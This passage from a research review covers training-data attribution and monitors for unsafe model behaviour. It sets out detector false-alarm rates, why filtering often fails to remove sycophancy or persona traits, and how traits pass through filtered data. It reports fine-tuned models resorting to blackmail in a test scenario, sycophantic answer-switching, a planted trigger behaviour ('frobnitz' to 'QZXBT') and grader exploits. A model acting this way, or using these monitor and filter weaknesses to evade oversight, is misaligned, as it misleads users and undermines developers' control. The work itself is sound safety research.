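F = Φ(Φ⁻¹(R) − d).

Reddy and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.604 for the misaligned Qwen model, which gives d = 0.37, and 0.865 for Mistral, which gives d = 1.56. The last three columns show precision for different shares of harmful data.

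| AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | 50% harmful | 10% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.604 | 80% | 68% | 54% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.604 | 20% | 11% | 64% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 0.865 | 80% | 24% | 77% | 27% | 0.3% |
| 0.865 | 20% | 0.8% | 96% | 73% | 2.4% |

Suppose the medical assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A detector as good as the one for Mistral could find 800 of the dangerous answers, but it would also flag about 2,100 sound ones. With a stricter threshold, it would find 200 and flag about 70 sound ones. If a detector with an AUROC of 0.604 were set to find 80% of the dangerous answers, the share of dangerous answers among those it flagged would be hardly higher than in a random selection.

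Real scores may not be normal, so these figures are only rough. The trait-space monitor's AUROC of 0.989 would imply a false positive rate of about 13% at its actual recall, but Nghiem and colleagues measured 2%. For another detector, the estimate could just as easily be too low, so a developer should measure the false positive rate at the intended threshold whenever possible.

### False alarms over a whole run

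A developer monitoring training cares more about how often a safe run triggers an alarm than about the share of safe checkpoints flagged. Nghiem and colleagues' main runs each had 13 checkpoints. If each safe checkpoint had a 2% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, about 23% of safe runs would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 0.23).

The errors are correlated, because consecutive checkpoints share most of their training and drift builds up gradually. A model that looks too suspicious at step 60 will probably look too suspicious at step 70. The regressor for each model can also repeat the same mistake in all of that model's runs. With 13 checkpoints per run, a 2% false-alarm rate per checkpoint could therefore mean false alarms in anywhere from 2% to 26% of safe runs. The share is 2% if every affected run triggers an alarm at all 13 checkpoints, and 26% if no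 run has more than one.

In the held-out test, 12 of the 36 runs stayed safe to the end. If errors were independent, about three of these safe runs would have had false alarms, but none did. All five false alarms came from four runs on risky financial advice that crossed the danger line within 20 steps, so those alarms were early and not really wrong. This is encouraging, but 12 runs is a small sample. Even if 22% of safe runs triggered false alarms, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 12 runs. All 12 also used the "evil numbers" data, which is an easy case.

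The same researchers report other cases of severe clustering. In the extreme-sports experiment, their linear regressor wrongly flagged 24.5% of safe checkpoints overall, but all 45 of Mistral's and none of Qwen's 70. In the long harmless runs, a classifier using the trait profile and step number flagged an average of 33% of Gemma's checkpoints over three calibrations that differed only in the random seed of one benign run. It flagged every checkpoint with one seed and none with the other two.

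A monitor can perform well on average across models and still be useless for one of them. Waiting for a second alarm in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms from errors that are independent between checkpoints, but it does little against an error that persists throughout a run. It is better to test the model's behaviour at the first alarm. If the model passes, the developer has good reason to suspect the monitor's calibration and can discount similar readings for the next few checkpoints.

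### What content labels can measure

A filter for training data can make three kinds of error, with different consequences. Most benchmarks label examples by their content, and those labels can be used to detect only one kind.

| Error | Example from the medical assistant's data | Result under content labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging harmless content | A refusal to help someone poison a relative | False positive |
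| Flagging harmful content that has little effect | A wrong dose that barely changes the model | True positive |
| Missing harmless-looking content that has a large effect | A numbered list that weakens refusals | True negative |

Labels also show when a filter misses openly harmful content, but not whether the missed example mattered. The content judge removed a fifth of Tulu 3 and left attack success almost unchanged, yet it might have scored well on a labelled benchmark.

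In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark with a more realistic share of harmful data, less than 1%. They mixed 66 to 97 unsafe examples from one of three sources into 10,000 ordinary conversations. In a second version, they also added 66 to 121 safe refusals of harmful requests. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly its average precision as recall rises from 0 to 100%. Ranking the examples at random would score about the share of unsafe examples, here under 0.01. The scores reported here are averages, and the three attribution methods used Llama 3.2 1B.

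| Method | Without added refusals | With added refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Activation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |

The refusals hardly affected WildGuard, which judges content, but greatly reduced the scores of the other methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, activation similarity fell from 0.989, the best average score of any method, to 0.585. SimpleLoRIF also flagged refusals. These false positives are especially harmful because deleting refusals removes safety training.

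These scores also depend on the choice of target. Jiao and colleagues used reference answers from the same sources as the unsafe training examples. When they instead used unsafe answers that the Pythia 1B model had written itself, the scores of every gradient method fell to about chance on two of the three sources. On one of them, LESS dropped from 1.000 to 0.002. A developer who has seen a model misbehave usually has only the model's own answer, so the main scores are probably too optimistic for that case.

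#### Comparing labels with retraining

Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples each method ranked highest and retrained the models. They compared the methods on three models and three sources of unsafe data, which gave nine cases. WildGuard had a higher AUPRC than LESS in seven of them, but in all nine, attack success was lower after removing LESS's choices than after removing WildGuard's. This agrees with the comparison of EK-FAC and WildGuard on bad advice.

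However, the individual differences are unreliable. Judging by the reported percentages, each test probably used only 10 or 30 prompts, with five answers to each. In one case, activation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.980, but attack success rose from 60% to 74% after the researchers removed the 30 examples it ranked highest. Removing unsafe examples is unlikely to have caused such a large increase, so random variation of 10 points or more seems possible.

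A test of factual knowledge in the same benchmark shows a much larger gap between the examples labeled as relevant and those that affect the model. The training data contained ten supporting sentences for each fact. With Llama 3.1 8B, a keyword search placed 87% of them in its top 50, and LESS placed 4%. The researchers then removed each method's top ten examples and retrained. The model still completed 39% of the facts correctly without the keyword search's examples, and 29% without LESS's. LESS found very few of the labeled sentences, but removing the examples it chose lowered accuracy more. The researchers do not report the effect of removing random examples, so some of the loss may come from having less data.

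#### A benchmark with known causes

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoid part of this problem by teaching a model invented facts. In one task, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learns that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model cannot have learned this in pretraining, so a correct answer must come from the documents about that function. The labels therefore identify causes much more reliably, though they still don't measure how much each document contributed.

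With one document per fact, recall was 0.70 for EK-FAC and about 0.9 for TRAK, another approximation to influence functions. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, recall fell to 0.45 for EK-FAC and below 0.1 for TRAK. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero.

Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in a document is usually concentrated in a few tokens, and that averaging over the whole document hides it. The usual loss, −log p, makes this worse. If the model assigns probability p to a token, the gradient of this loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. For a token the model predicts with 99% confidence, the loss gradient is therefore only 1% of the log-odds gradient, even if that token states the fact. In the hardest setting, with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents added,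 Yu and colleagues tried two changes to the plain dot product of gradients.

| Scoring method | Recall |
|---|---|
| All tokens, usual loss | 0.01 |
| Top ten tokens, usual loss | 0.30 |
| All tokens, negative log-odds | 0.35 |
| Top ten tokens, negative log-odds | 1.00 |

This could help with the medical assistant, where the dangerous part of a long answer may be a single number. But the benchmark tests facts, not safety, and a keyword search does well on it because the documents and questions share distinctive names. A developer still has to change the data and retrain to find harmless-looking examples with a large effect.

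### Setting the threshold by the response

The right threshold depends on what the developer will do with a flag. Let p be the probability that a flagged item is harmful, C the cost of acting if it is harmless, and B the net benefit of acting if it is harmful. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (B + C).

With made-up but plausible costs for the medical assistant, this gives very different thresholds.

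| Response | C | B | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a behavioural test | $5 | $995 | 0.5% |
| Delete one training answer | $1 | $19 | 5% |
| Halt the run immediately | $3,000 | $1,000 | 75% |

A false alarm that leads to a behavioural test wastes only a few dollars, so the alarm should be sensitive. Nghiem and colleagues chose their 6% threshold partly by a score that gives precision twice the weight of recall, which seems backwards for a monitor meant mainly to trigger tests. Lowering the alarm threshold while still defining a dangerous checkpoint as one above 6% can be worthwhile. For the recalibrated 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, an alarm at 3.5% would have caught two more of the 55 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged two of the 62 safe ones, though the researchers again needed the test labels to find that threshold.

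For deletion, C depends on how easily the developer can replace the data. In the million-example dataset, deleting everything the detector flags removes 2.1% of the data, including 900 harmful examples. This may be reasonable even at 4% precision, since deleting a random fifth of Tulu 3 barely affected the models' abilities. The medical assistant's developer has less data to spare, and should have a person check flagged answers on topics with few examples. Refusals also need a higher threshold than other examples. A content classifier could pick them out of the flagged list, but the developer should not use it to unflag everything that looks harmless, because that would keep the examples that only an attribution method can find.

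Halting immediately has the highest threshold because it gains little over testing first. If training continues during the test and the model fails, the developer loses only a few training steps. The test can also justify a halt when the alarm alone does not. If 1 in 100 checkpoints were dangerous, an alarm from the trait-space monitor would be correct about a third of the time, well below the 75% threshold for halting. Suppose a behavioural test then fails 95% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones, with errors independent of the monitor's. If the model failed this test, the probability that it was dangerous would rise from a third to about 96%, enough to halt the run.

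## When removing the flagged data does not remove the behaviour

Assigning a fixed value to each harmful answer deleted assumes that every deletion improves the model. This is reasonable if a small set of examples causes the behaviour. But if thousands of examples each contribute a little, or if almost any training data would bring out the behaviour, deleting the flagged examples may have very little effect on it, even if the ranking is perfect.

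### Concentrated and spread causes

Suppose the medical assistant has started telling users what they want to hear, and its 10,000 training answers together contribute 1,000 units to this habit. If the cause is concentrated, 200 answers contribute 5 units each and the rest contribute nothing. If it is spread out, every answer contributes between 0.05 and 0.15 units. In either case, the developer removes 1,000 answers.

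| How the developer chooses | Concentrated cause | Spread cause |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 1,000 units removed | 145 units removed |
| At random | 100 units removed | 100 units removed |

When the cause is spread across many answers, removing them in the order given by the perfect ranking works barely better than removing them at random. The habit may also level off as the contributions add up. If it reaches full strength at 300 units of contribution, the developer would have to remove about 5,800 answers before seeing any improvement, even with the perfect ranking.

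Attribution can therefore be tested only where there is a cause to find, so Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted examples to create a concentrated one. Removing the planted examples weakened the behaviour, while removing random ones did not.

### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, looked for the causes of behaviours that nobody had planted. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's fine-tuning data.

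They chose seven behaviours that distinguished the fine-tuned model from the mid-trained one:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

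For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the training examples with four kinds of method: a probe, a language-model judge that read every example, activation-based scores modelled on Goodfire's, and EK-FAC. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and scored the new model on 100 questions. Refusal was the only behaviour for which this reliably worked better than removing the same number of examples at random.

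Removing 2,500 examples chosen for validating feelings did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the full dataset, or roughly 50 examples, contained "valid" along with a word like "feelings" or "concern".

Filtering with the probe for ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on everything else. Fine-tuning had largely failed to turn it into an assistant. A developer who measured only the target behaviour would have mistaken this for a success of the filter.

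Rosser and Lee also trained the mid-trained model on coding problems alone. Six of the seven behaviours still appeared, though bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker. Refusal did not increase, but it returned when the researchers added back the examples that the probe or judge had ranked highest for it. Refusal therefore seems to depend on an identifiable part of the data.

In another test, deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold. This result is hard to explain if the model learns to use bold by imitating examples, but it is surprising enough to need replication.

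These experiments were small, which limits what they can show. The fine-tuned model gave a usable, in-role answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's published model, so noise may have hidden some differences between filters.

### A control with a known source

Rosser and Lee checked that their methods could work at all by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, while training on the ordinary conversations alone did not. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained without them.

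| Method | Risky examples removed | Ordinary examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation-based | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly work on this data, so their failure on the OLMo behaviours is unlikely to be a simple coding mistake. It is less clear that EK-FAC works, because its result differs from random removal by only 1.8 points, which could easily be sampling noise when each rate comes from at most 800 answers. EK-FAC also removed more risky examples than the activation-based method, yet left about twice as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples removed is again a poor guide to the effect of removing them.

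The control is easier than the main experiment because the bad half of the data is about one recognisable subject, and because the researchers removed as many examples as that half contained. In the main experiment, they removed at most a quarter of the data and had no known source to target. The control shows that these methods can remove a distinct source when the developer can accept losing all of it, but it does not show that they could find a subtle one.

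### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a behaviour closer to a real safety problem. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions it could answer correctly, then had the user challenge its answer, for example with "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after.

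The 260,000 preference pairs used for DPO seem to contain no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% involve more than one turn. In 11 pairs a user corrects a fact, and none of those pairs is sycophantic. The pairs also do not generally reward agreement. A judge found that 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones endorsed the user's stance. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time.

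The researchers then ranked the pairs with Goodfire's behaviour vector. Goodfire had used this vector to select 30,000 pairs for removal, which cut harmful compliance in OLMo 2 by 63%. When the researchers removed as many as 60,000 pairs, sycophancy did not fall.

The cause appears to be which model wrote each answer. In about half of the pairs, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the very small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The large model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. Training on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected labels swapped gave 0.6%.

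The DPO objective suggests why. If model C writes every preferred answer y and model R writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

ln [p_C(y) / p_R(y)],

which is high for answers that C is much more likely to write than R. Learning this reward makes the trained model more like C and less like R, perhaps even in conversations unlike any in the data. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different pairs of authors and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the authors' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, which removes the contrast with R, produced less than half of DPO's increase.

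The behaviour vector might have missed a concentrated cause, so the researchers tried a second method, which scores a pair by how much a system prompt describing the behaviour raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With OLMo's usual training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random pairs. The same method did work on an older preference dataset, Tulu 2.5. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the data and see no improvement. These results make a cause spread across the data much more likely than a hidden group of bad pairs, though two failed searches cannot rule out such a group.

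Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, appear to have found the opposite pattern. In three datasets of human preferences, they measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had made a valid claim. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

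The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues read the labels and found agreement concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, but did not train a model on them. Blank and colleagues trained models and found an effect that reading the pairs would not have predicted, since the rejected answers were slightly more agreeable. The datasets also differ, because people chose the preferred answers in the first study, while in the second the preference depended largely on who wrote each answer. A developer with human votes might sensibly rebalance the conversations where agreement is inappropriate. For the OLMo 3 pairs, it would make more sense to choose authors with similar rates of sycophancy.

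### What each explanation predicts

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why filtering failed to remove the behaviour. The cause may be spread across all the fine-tuning data. Or the model may have learned the behaviour earlier, as part of an assistant persona, and fine-tuning only brings that persona out, much as fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o.

| Experiment | Spread cause | Existing persona |
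|---|---|---|
| Remove the top-ranked tenth | Slightly better than random removal at most | No change while enough assistant data remains |
| Train only on coding answers | The behaviour appears if coding answers carry the signal too | The behaviour appears |
| Use answers written by another model | The behaviour follows the new author | The behaviour stays, unless the new answers suggest another persona |
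| Start from a model without the persona | Filtering still fails | Filtering works better |

Rosser and Lee favour the persona explanation for most of the behaviours they studied. The mid-trained model often drifts off task, which makes it look less like the fine-tuned model than it is. When they counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay," most of the differences in behaviour shrank. They also cut off the fine-tuned model's answers just before the behaviour appeared and let the mid-trained model continue. It usually produced the behaviour too, except for refusal and validating feelings.

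They then repeated the removal experiment for two behaviours, starting from the model as it was before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, as the persona explanation predicts. But models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants, so the result supports that explanation only weakly. Validating feelings is also hard for the persona explanation to account for, because the model seems to have learned it during fine-tuning, yet filtering failed in the main experiment.

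The sycophancy results fit better with a cause spread across many answers. If DPO had merely brought out a sycophantic persona the model already had, swapping the labels should not have reduced sycophancy to almost nothing. The explanations are compatible, though, since small cues in thousands of answers could together determine which persona the model adopts.

In the extreme case, every example contributes to the behaviour. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits by training on its outputs, even after filtering has removed every visible trace of those traits. When the two models share their starting parameters, any sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the text is about, so no content filter can prevent this.

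### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) tests these explanations by changing who wrote the training answers. The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. When a stronger Gemini model wrote the answers, the fine-tuned model resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario and doubted that the year was 2026. When it trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from other models, these traits largely disappeared, so pretraining had not fixed them. The stronger Gemini model and the one being trained also had different starting parameters, which counts against subliminal learning as the explanation.

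The team next changed which model wrote the answers for only part of the data. For blackmail, this part was the 540 prompts where either model's answer involved role-play. For doubts about the date, it was the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers on only these prompts was enough to produce the trait, and replacing Gemini's answers on only these prompts with the other models' answers was enough to remove it. But deleting these prompts while keeping Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect.

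A small group of examples can control a behaviour even when deleting those examples leaves the behaviour unchanged. After deletion, the model has no examples of how to handle role-play, so it generalises from Gemini's other answers. Replacing the examples trains the model to behave differently in those situations.

Conmy (2026) largely reproduced this in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, using open models from different families. Training on 20,000 answers by Gemma 4 raised a Nemotron model's blackmail rate from about 5% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26.2%, while replacing the answers to those prompts with another model's reduced it to 8.7%.

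Conmy also trained a small Llama model on answers by a Qwen model that often denies facts the Chinese government censors. A filter flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training examples as related to China. After the filter removed them, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the documented facts it was asked about, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced this to about 5%.

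*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting and correcting the same examples of harmful advice. Half the training data was bad medical advice and half was ordinary conversation. The bad answers to delete or correct were chosen at random, and a language model wrote the corrections.

| Share of bad answers changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after correction |
|---|---|---|
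| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, because each condition had only three training runs, but the differences at 25% and 50% are statistically significant. Rewording bad answers without correcting them showed no clear benefit, so the correct content probably matters more than the fresh wording.

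Part of the benefit comes from adding good data. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, misalignment fell to 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. After a model had become misaligned, a short round of training on correct answers reduced the rate from 28.5% to about 2.4%, whether the questions were new or ones it had learned to answer badly. A developer might therefore repair the medical assistant without knowing which examples had caused the problem. But Epifano cautions that such training may hide misalignment, which could then reappear on prompts that resemble the original training data.

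### Rewriting the influential examples

If replacing an answer does more than deleting it, tests based on deletion may understate the value of attribution. A linear estimate shows why. Deleting one of N training examples changes the target by about −I(x, y)/N, where I(x, y) is the influence of answer y to prompt x. Replacing y with a new answer y′ changes it by about

[I(x, y′) − I(x, y)] / N.

Suppose the target is refusing harmful requests, the original answer's influence is −2, and a clear refusal to the same prompt would have an influence of 10. Deleting the original answer increases the target by 2/N, and replacing it with the refusal increases the target by 12/N.

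In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They mainly targeted abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to choose the 2.5% of examples that most strengthened or most weakened abstention. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their answers, and retrained each time with the data in the same order.

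Deleting the flagged examples or giving them extra weight had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the answers in those examples as abstentions made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were much larger than those from rewriting random examples.

The influence ranking also worked better than a concept direction for choosing examples to rewrite as abstentions. The examples with the highest projection onto a direction for unanswerable questions were often abstentions already, which left little to improve. The influence ranking selected related prompts with more room for change.

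The researchers repeated the experiment for safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. These are the model's scores on harmful jailbreak prompts. Higher is safer, and the model scored 0.792 with the original data.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Examples ranked as strengthening refusal | Examples ranked as weakening refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
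| Rewrite as safe answers | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as unsafe answers | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Choosing examples by influence ranking clearly helped when the aim was to make the model safer. It mattered less for making the model unsafe on this test, where rewriting random examples did almost as much damage, though the ranking worked better than random choice on some other safety tests. The safest version also refused too many harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which lowered its score on a test of such requests from 0.516 to 0.252.

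These results show that influence scores can find examples that are useful to rewrite when teaching a behaviour, but not that those examples caused the behaviour in the first place. If the original answers had been the main cause, deleting them should have had a consistent effect. Influence is also not always the best way to choose what to rewrite. In Epifano's experiment, correcting the 10% of bad answers that a content judge rated most harmful reduced misalignment to 22.3%, while correcting the same number chosen by an attribution method reduced it to 25.1%, about the same as correcting bad answers at random.

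In the medical assistant's data, a pharmacist could correct the wrong doses that a content judge finds. For other behaviours, the better answer may be less obvious. Luo and colleagues expect their method to work most naturally for behaviours where the better answer is clear, such as abstention and refusal.

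## Attribution in reinforcement learning

When the medical assistant's developer deletes or rewrites one SFT answer, the other 9,999 stay the same. In RL, the model writes its own training answers, called rollouts, so changing what it learns from one rollout also changes the rollouts it produces later. An influence score that treats the dataset as fixed leaves out the effect on later rollouts.

### Replaying a run and rerunning it

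*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a rollout's influence. Both give the rollout slightly more or less weight and measure the change in the final model. A replay keeps all the later training data as it was, while an intervention has the changed model generate new data from that point on. The two measurements are the same when the dataset is fixed, but in RL they can have opposite signs.

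Rege proves this with a learner that chooses between two actions in each of two rounds. Suppose the medical assistant can answer a question about a child's dose by naming a dose or by referring the parent to a pharmacist. A grader always rewards a dose, and rewards a referral 95% of the time. At first, the assistant names a dose with probability 25%. In round 1 it names a dose and is rewarded, which raises the probability to 50%. With a deliberately large learning rate, round 2 then has three possible outcomes.

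| Round 2 | Probability | Final probability of naming a dose |
|---|---|---|
| Names a dose, rewarded | 50% | 98.2% |
| Refers the parent, rewarded | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| Refers the parent, not rewarded | 2.5% | 50% |

If round 1 had 10% more weight, the assistant would enter round 2 with a 52.7% probability of naming a dose instead of 50%. In a replay, the events of round 2 stay the same. Rege's update rule takes smaller steps after likely actions and larger steps after unlikely ones, so both rewarded paths end slightly lower, at 98.0% and 1.6%. On average, the final probability of naming a dose falls by 0.12 percentage points. In an intervention, the assistant is also more likely to name a dose in round 2, and the final probability rises by 2.5 percentage points. A developer who relied on the replay would wrongly conclude that the round 1 rollout had made the assistant slightly less likely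 to name a dose.

Rege's general result is

intervention effect = average replay effect + Σ Q′(c)F(c),

where c is a possible continuation of training, F(c) is the target's value at the end of it, and Q′(c) is the rate at which its probability changes as the rollout gains weight. For a fixed dataset, Q′(c) is zero. In the example, per unit of weight, the replay effect is −0.012 and the sum is 0.258, which gives 0.246.

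In general, no amount of replaying can recover the missing term. Rege constructs pairs of environments in which every replay has the same result but the interventions have different results. The term can be recovered if the model affects future data only through its own choices, with known probabilities. RL on a language model meets this condition if the prompts and the grader don't depend on the model. The developer could then reweight each continuation by how much more or less likely the changed model was to produce it. But this requires averaging over many continuations from the same point, and a developer normally has only one.

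In the two-action case, the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as neither action becomes too rare. But Rege's bound grows with the number of remaining rounds and becomes very loose for rare actions. A new bad behaviour usually starts out rare, so the bound is of little use in the case that matters most for safety.

### Scoring rollouts within one round

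Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by limiting attribution to a single round. They use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that collects a buffer of rollouts, takes several gradient steps on it, and then collects a new one. Within a round, the data is fixed. Each record in the buffer has an estimated advantage, Â, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. The target is

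f(θ) = average of Â log π(action | situation),

which rises when the model makes better-than-expected actions more likely. A record's score is the dot product of the target's gradient and the gradient of the PPO objective on that record, so this is gradient tracing over a short window. It doesn't estimate how the finished model would differ without the record, and the researchers acknowledge that the score has no clear counterfactual meaning.

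In FrozenLake, a small navigation game, Hu and colleagues compared the estimated advantages with more accurate ones from repeated simulation. Many of the lowest-scoring records had advantages with the wrong sign, so the algorithm was rewarding bad moves or penalising good ones. They then removed low-scoring records from each buffer before updating the model. Across their game and control tasks, training needed 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO, while removing random records made training worse. Removing every record with a negative score often discarded too many.

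They also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to produce less toxic text. Filtering removed about half of the rollouts and cut total training time to roughly a quarter.

These results concern how quickly a model learns to earn reward. If the grader has a loophole, a rollout that exploits it earns a high reward and would probably get a high score, so the same filter might make the model learn the exploit faster. A safety monitor would need a different target. Hu and colleagues also defined a target for a single chosen action and used it to trace how a simulated driver learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those that rewarded slowing down, whatever the situation. Later, the most influential ones came from similar traffic situations, and near the end the scores were mostly noise.

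### Following influence across rounds

A score from one round can be misleading over several. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found records that looked harmful within their own round but improved the model later. Their method estimates the effect of removing one use of a record from one training step, including its effect on later rollouts. They track the resulting difference in the parameters, Δ, from step to step:

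Δⱼ = (I − ηH)Δⱼ₋₁ + BΔ₀.

The first term describes how later training shrinks or amplifies the difference, as in the formula for the influence of an SFT example at one step. The second term does not appear in that formula. In it, Δ₀ is the difference at the start of the round, when the model generated the round's data, and B describes how a change in the model at that point alters the updates by changing which rollouts it produces. The record's score is the dot product of the final Δ and the target's gradient.

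Liu and colleagues compared the scores with the results of retraining over two rounds, letting the retrained model generate new data. For Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots, they removed thousands of records at a time and correlated the predicted effects with the measured ones. For FrozenLake, they estimated the effects of individual removals.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
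| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF without the second term | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Full RL-IF | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

The effect on later data made no measurable difference for the robots, but it seems to matter in FrozenLake, where the learning rate was 50 times higher and the loss curved much less. However, the first two FrozenLake figures have standard errors of about 0.16. Correlations near 0.2 are also low, and two rounds are few compared with the hundreds in a full run.

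The scores were still good enough for filtering. Liu and colleagues ran up to five rounds, removed a set share of the records, usually the 10% with the most harmful scores, then returned to the start and trained again on the rest. On average, this matched the performance of ordinary PPO with 42.8% fewer rollouts, but it took 3% longer in Ant and 16% longer in FrozenLake. On the toxicity task, training was more than three times as fast as with ordinary PPO and more than twice as fast as with Hu and colleagues' filter. That filter therefore seems to have helped much less here than in Hu and colleagues' own test, which used a different version of PPO.

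### A planted behaviour with a known cause

Nautiyal built BehaviorTrace to trace an unwanted behaviour to the rollouts that caused it, which none of these tests did. Nautiyal planted the behaviour so that the right answer was known. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to reply with the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained another made-up word, "frobnitz". Training began with 10 SFT examples of this. During the first 200 of 1,000 RL steps, a random half of the rollouts received a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. A perfect method would rank the rollouts that received the bonus above all others.

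Nautiyal retrained models without the bonus rollouts to test whether those rollouts helped cause the behaviour. Its rate fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three random seeds. This test used earlier runs in which the bonus was available throughout training, so it supports the main experiment only indirectly. With one seed, the model still showed the behaviour about 65% of the time without the bonus rollouts, because of the SFT examples.

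#### Gradient size

The first test used one gradient for each training step, so all the rollouts in a step got the same score. The table gives the precision of the n highest-ranked rollouts, where n is the number of bonus rollouts.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the target | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Gradient size, no target | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
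| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The targeted methods are more than four times better than chance, but ranking steps by gradient size, which uses no information about QZXBT, did best with two of the three seeds.

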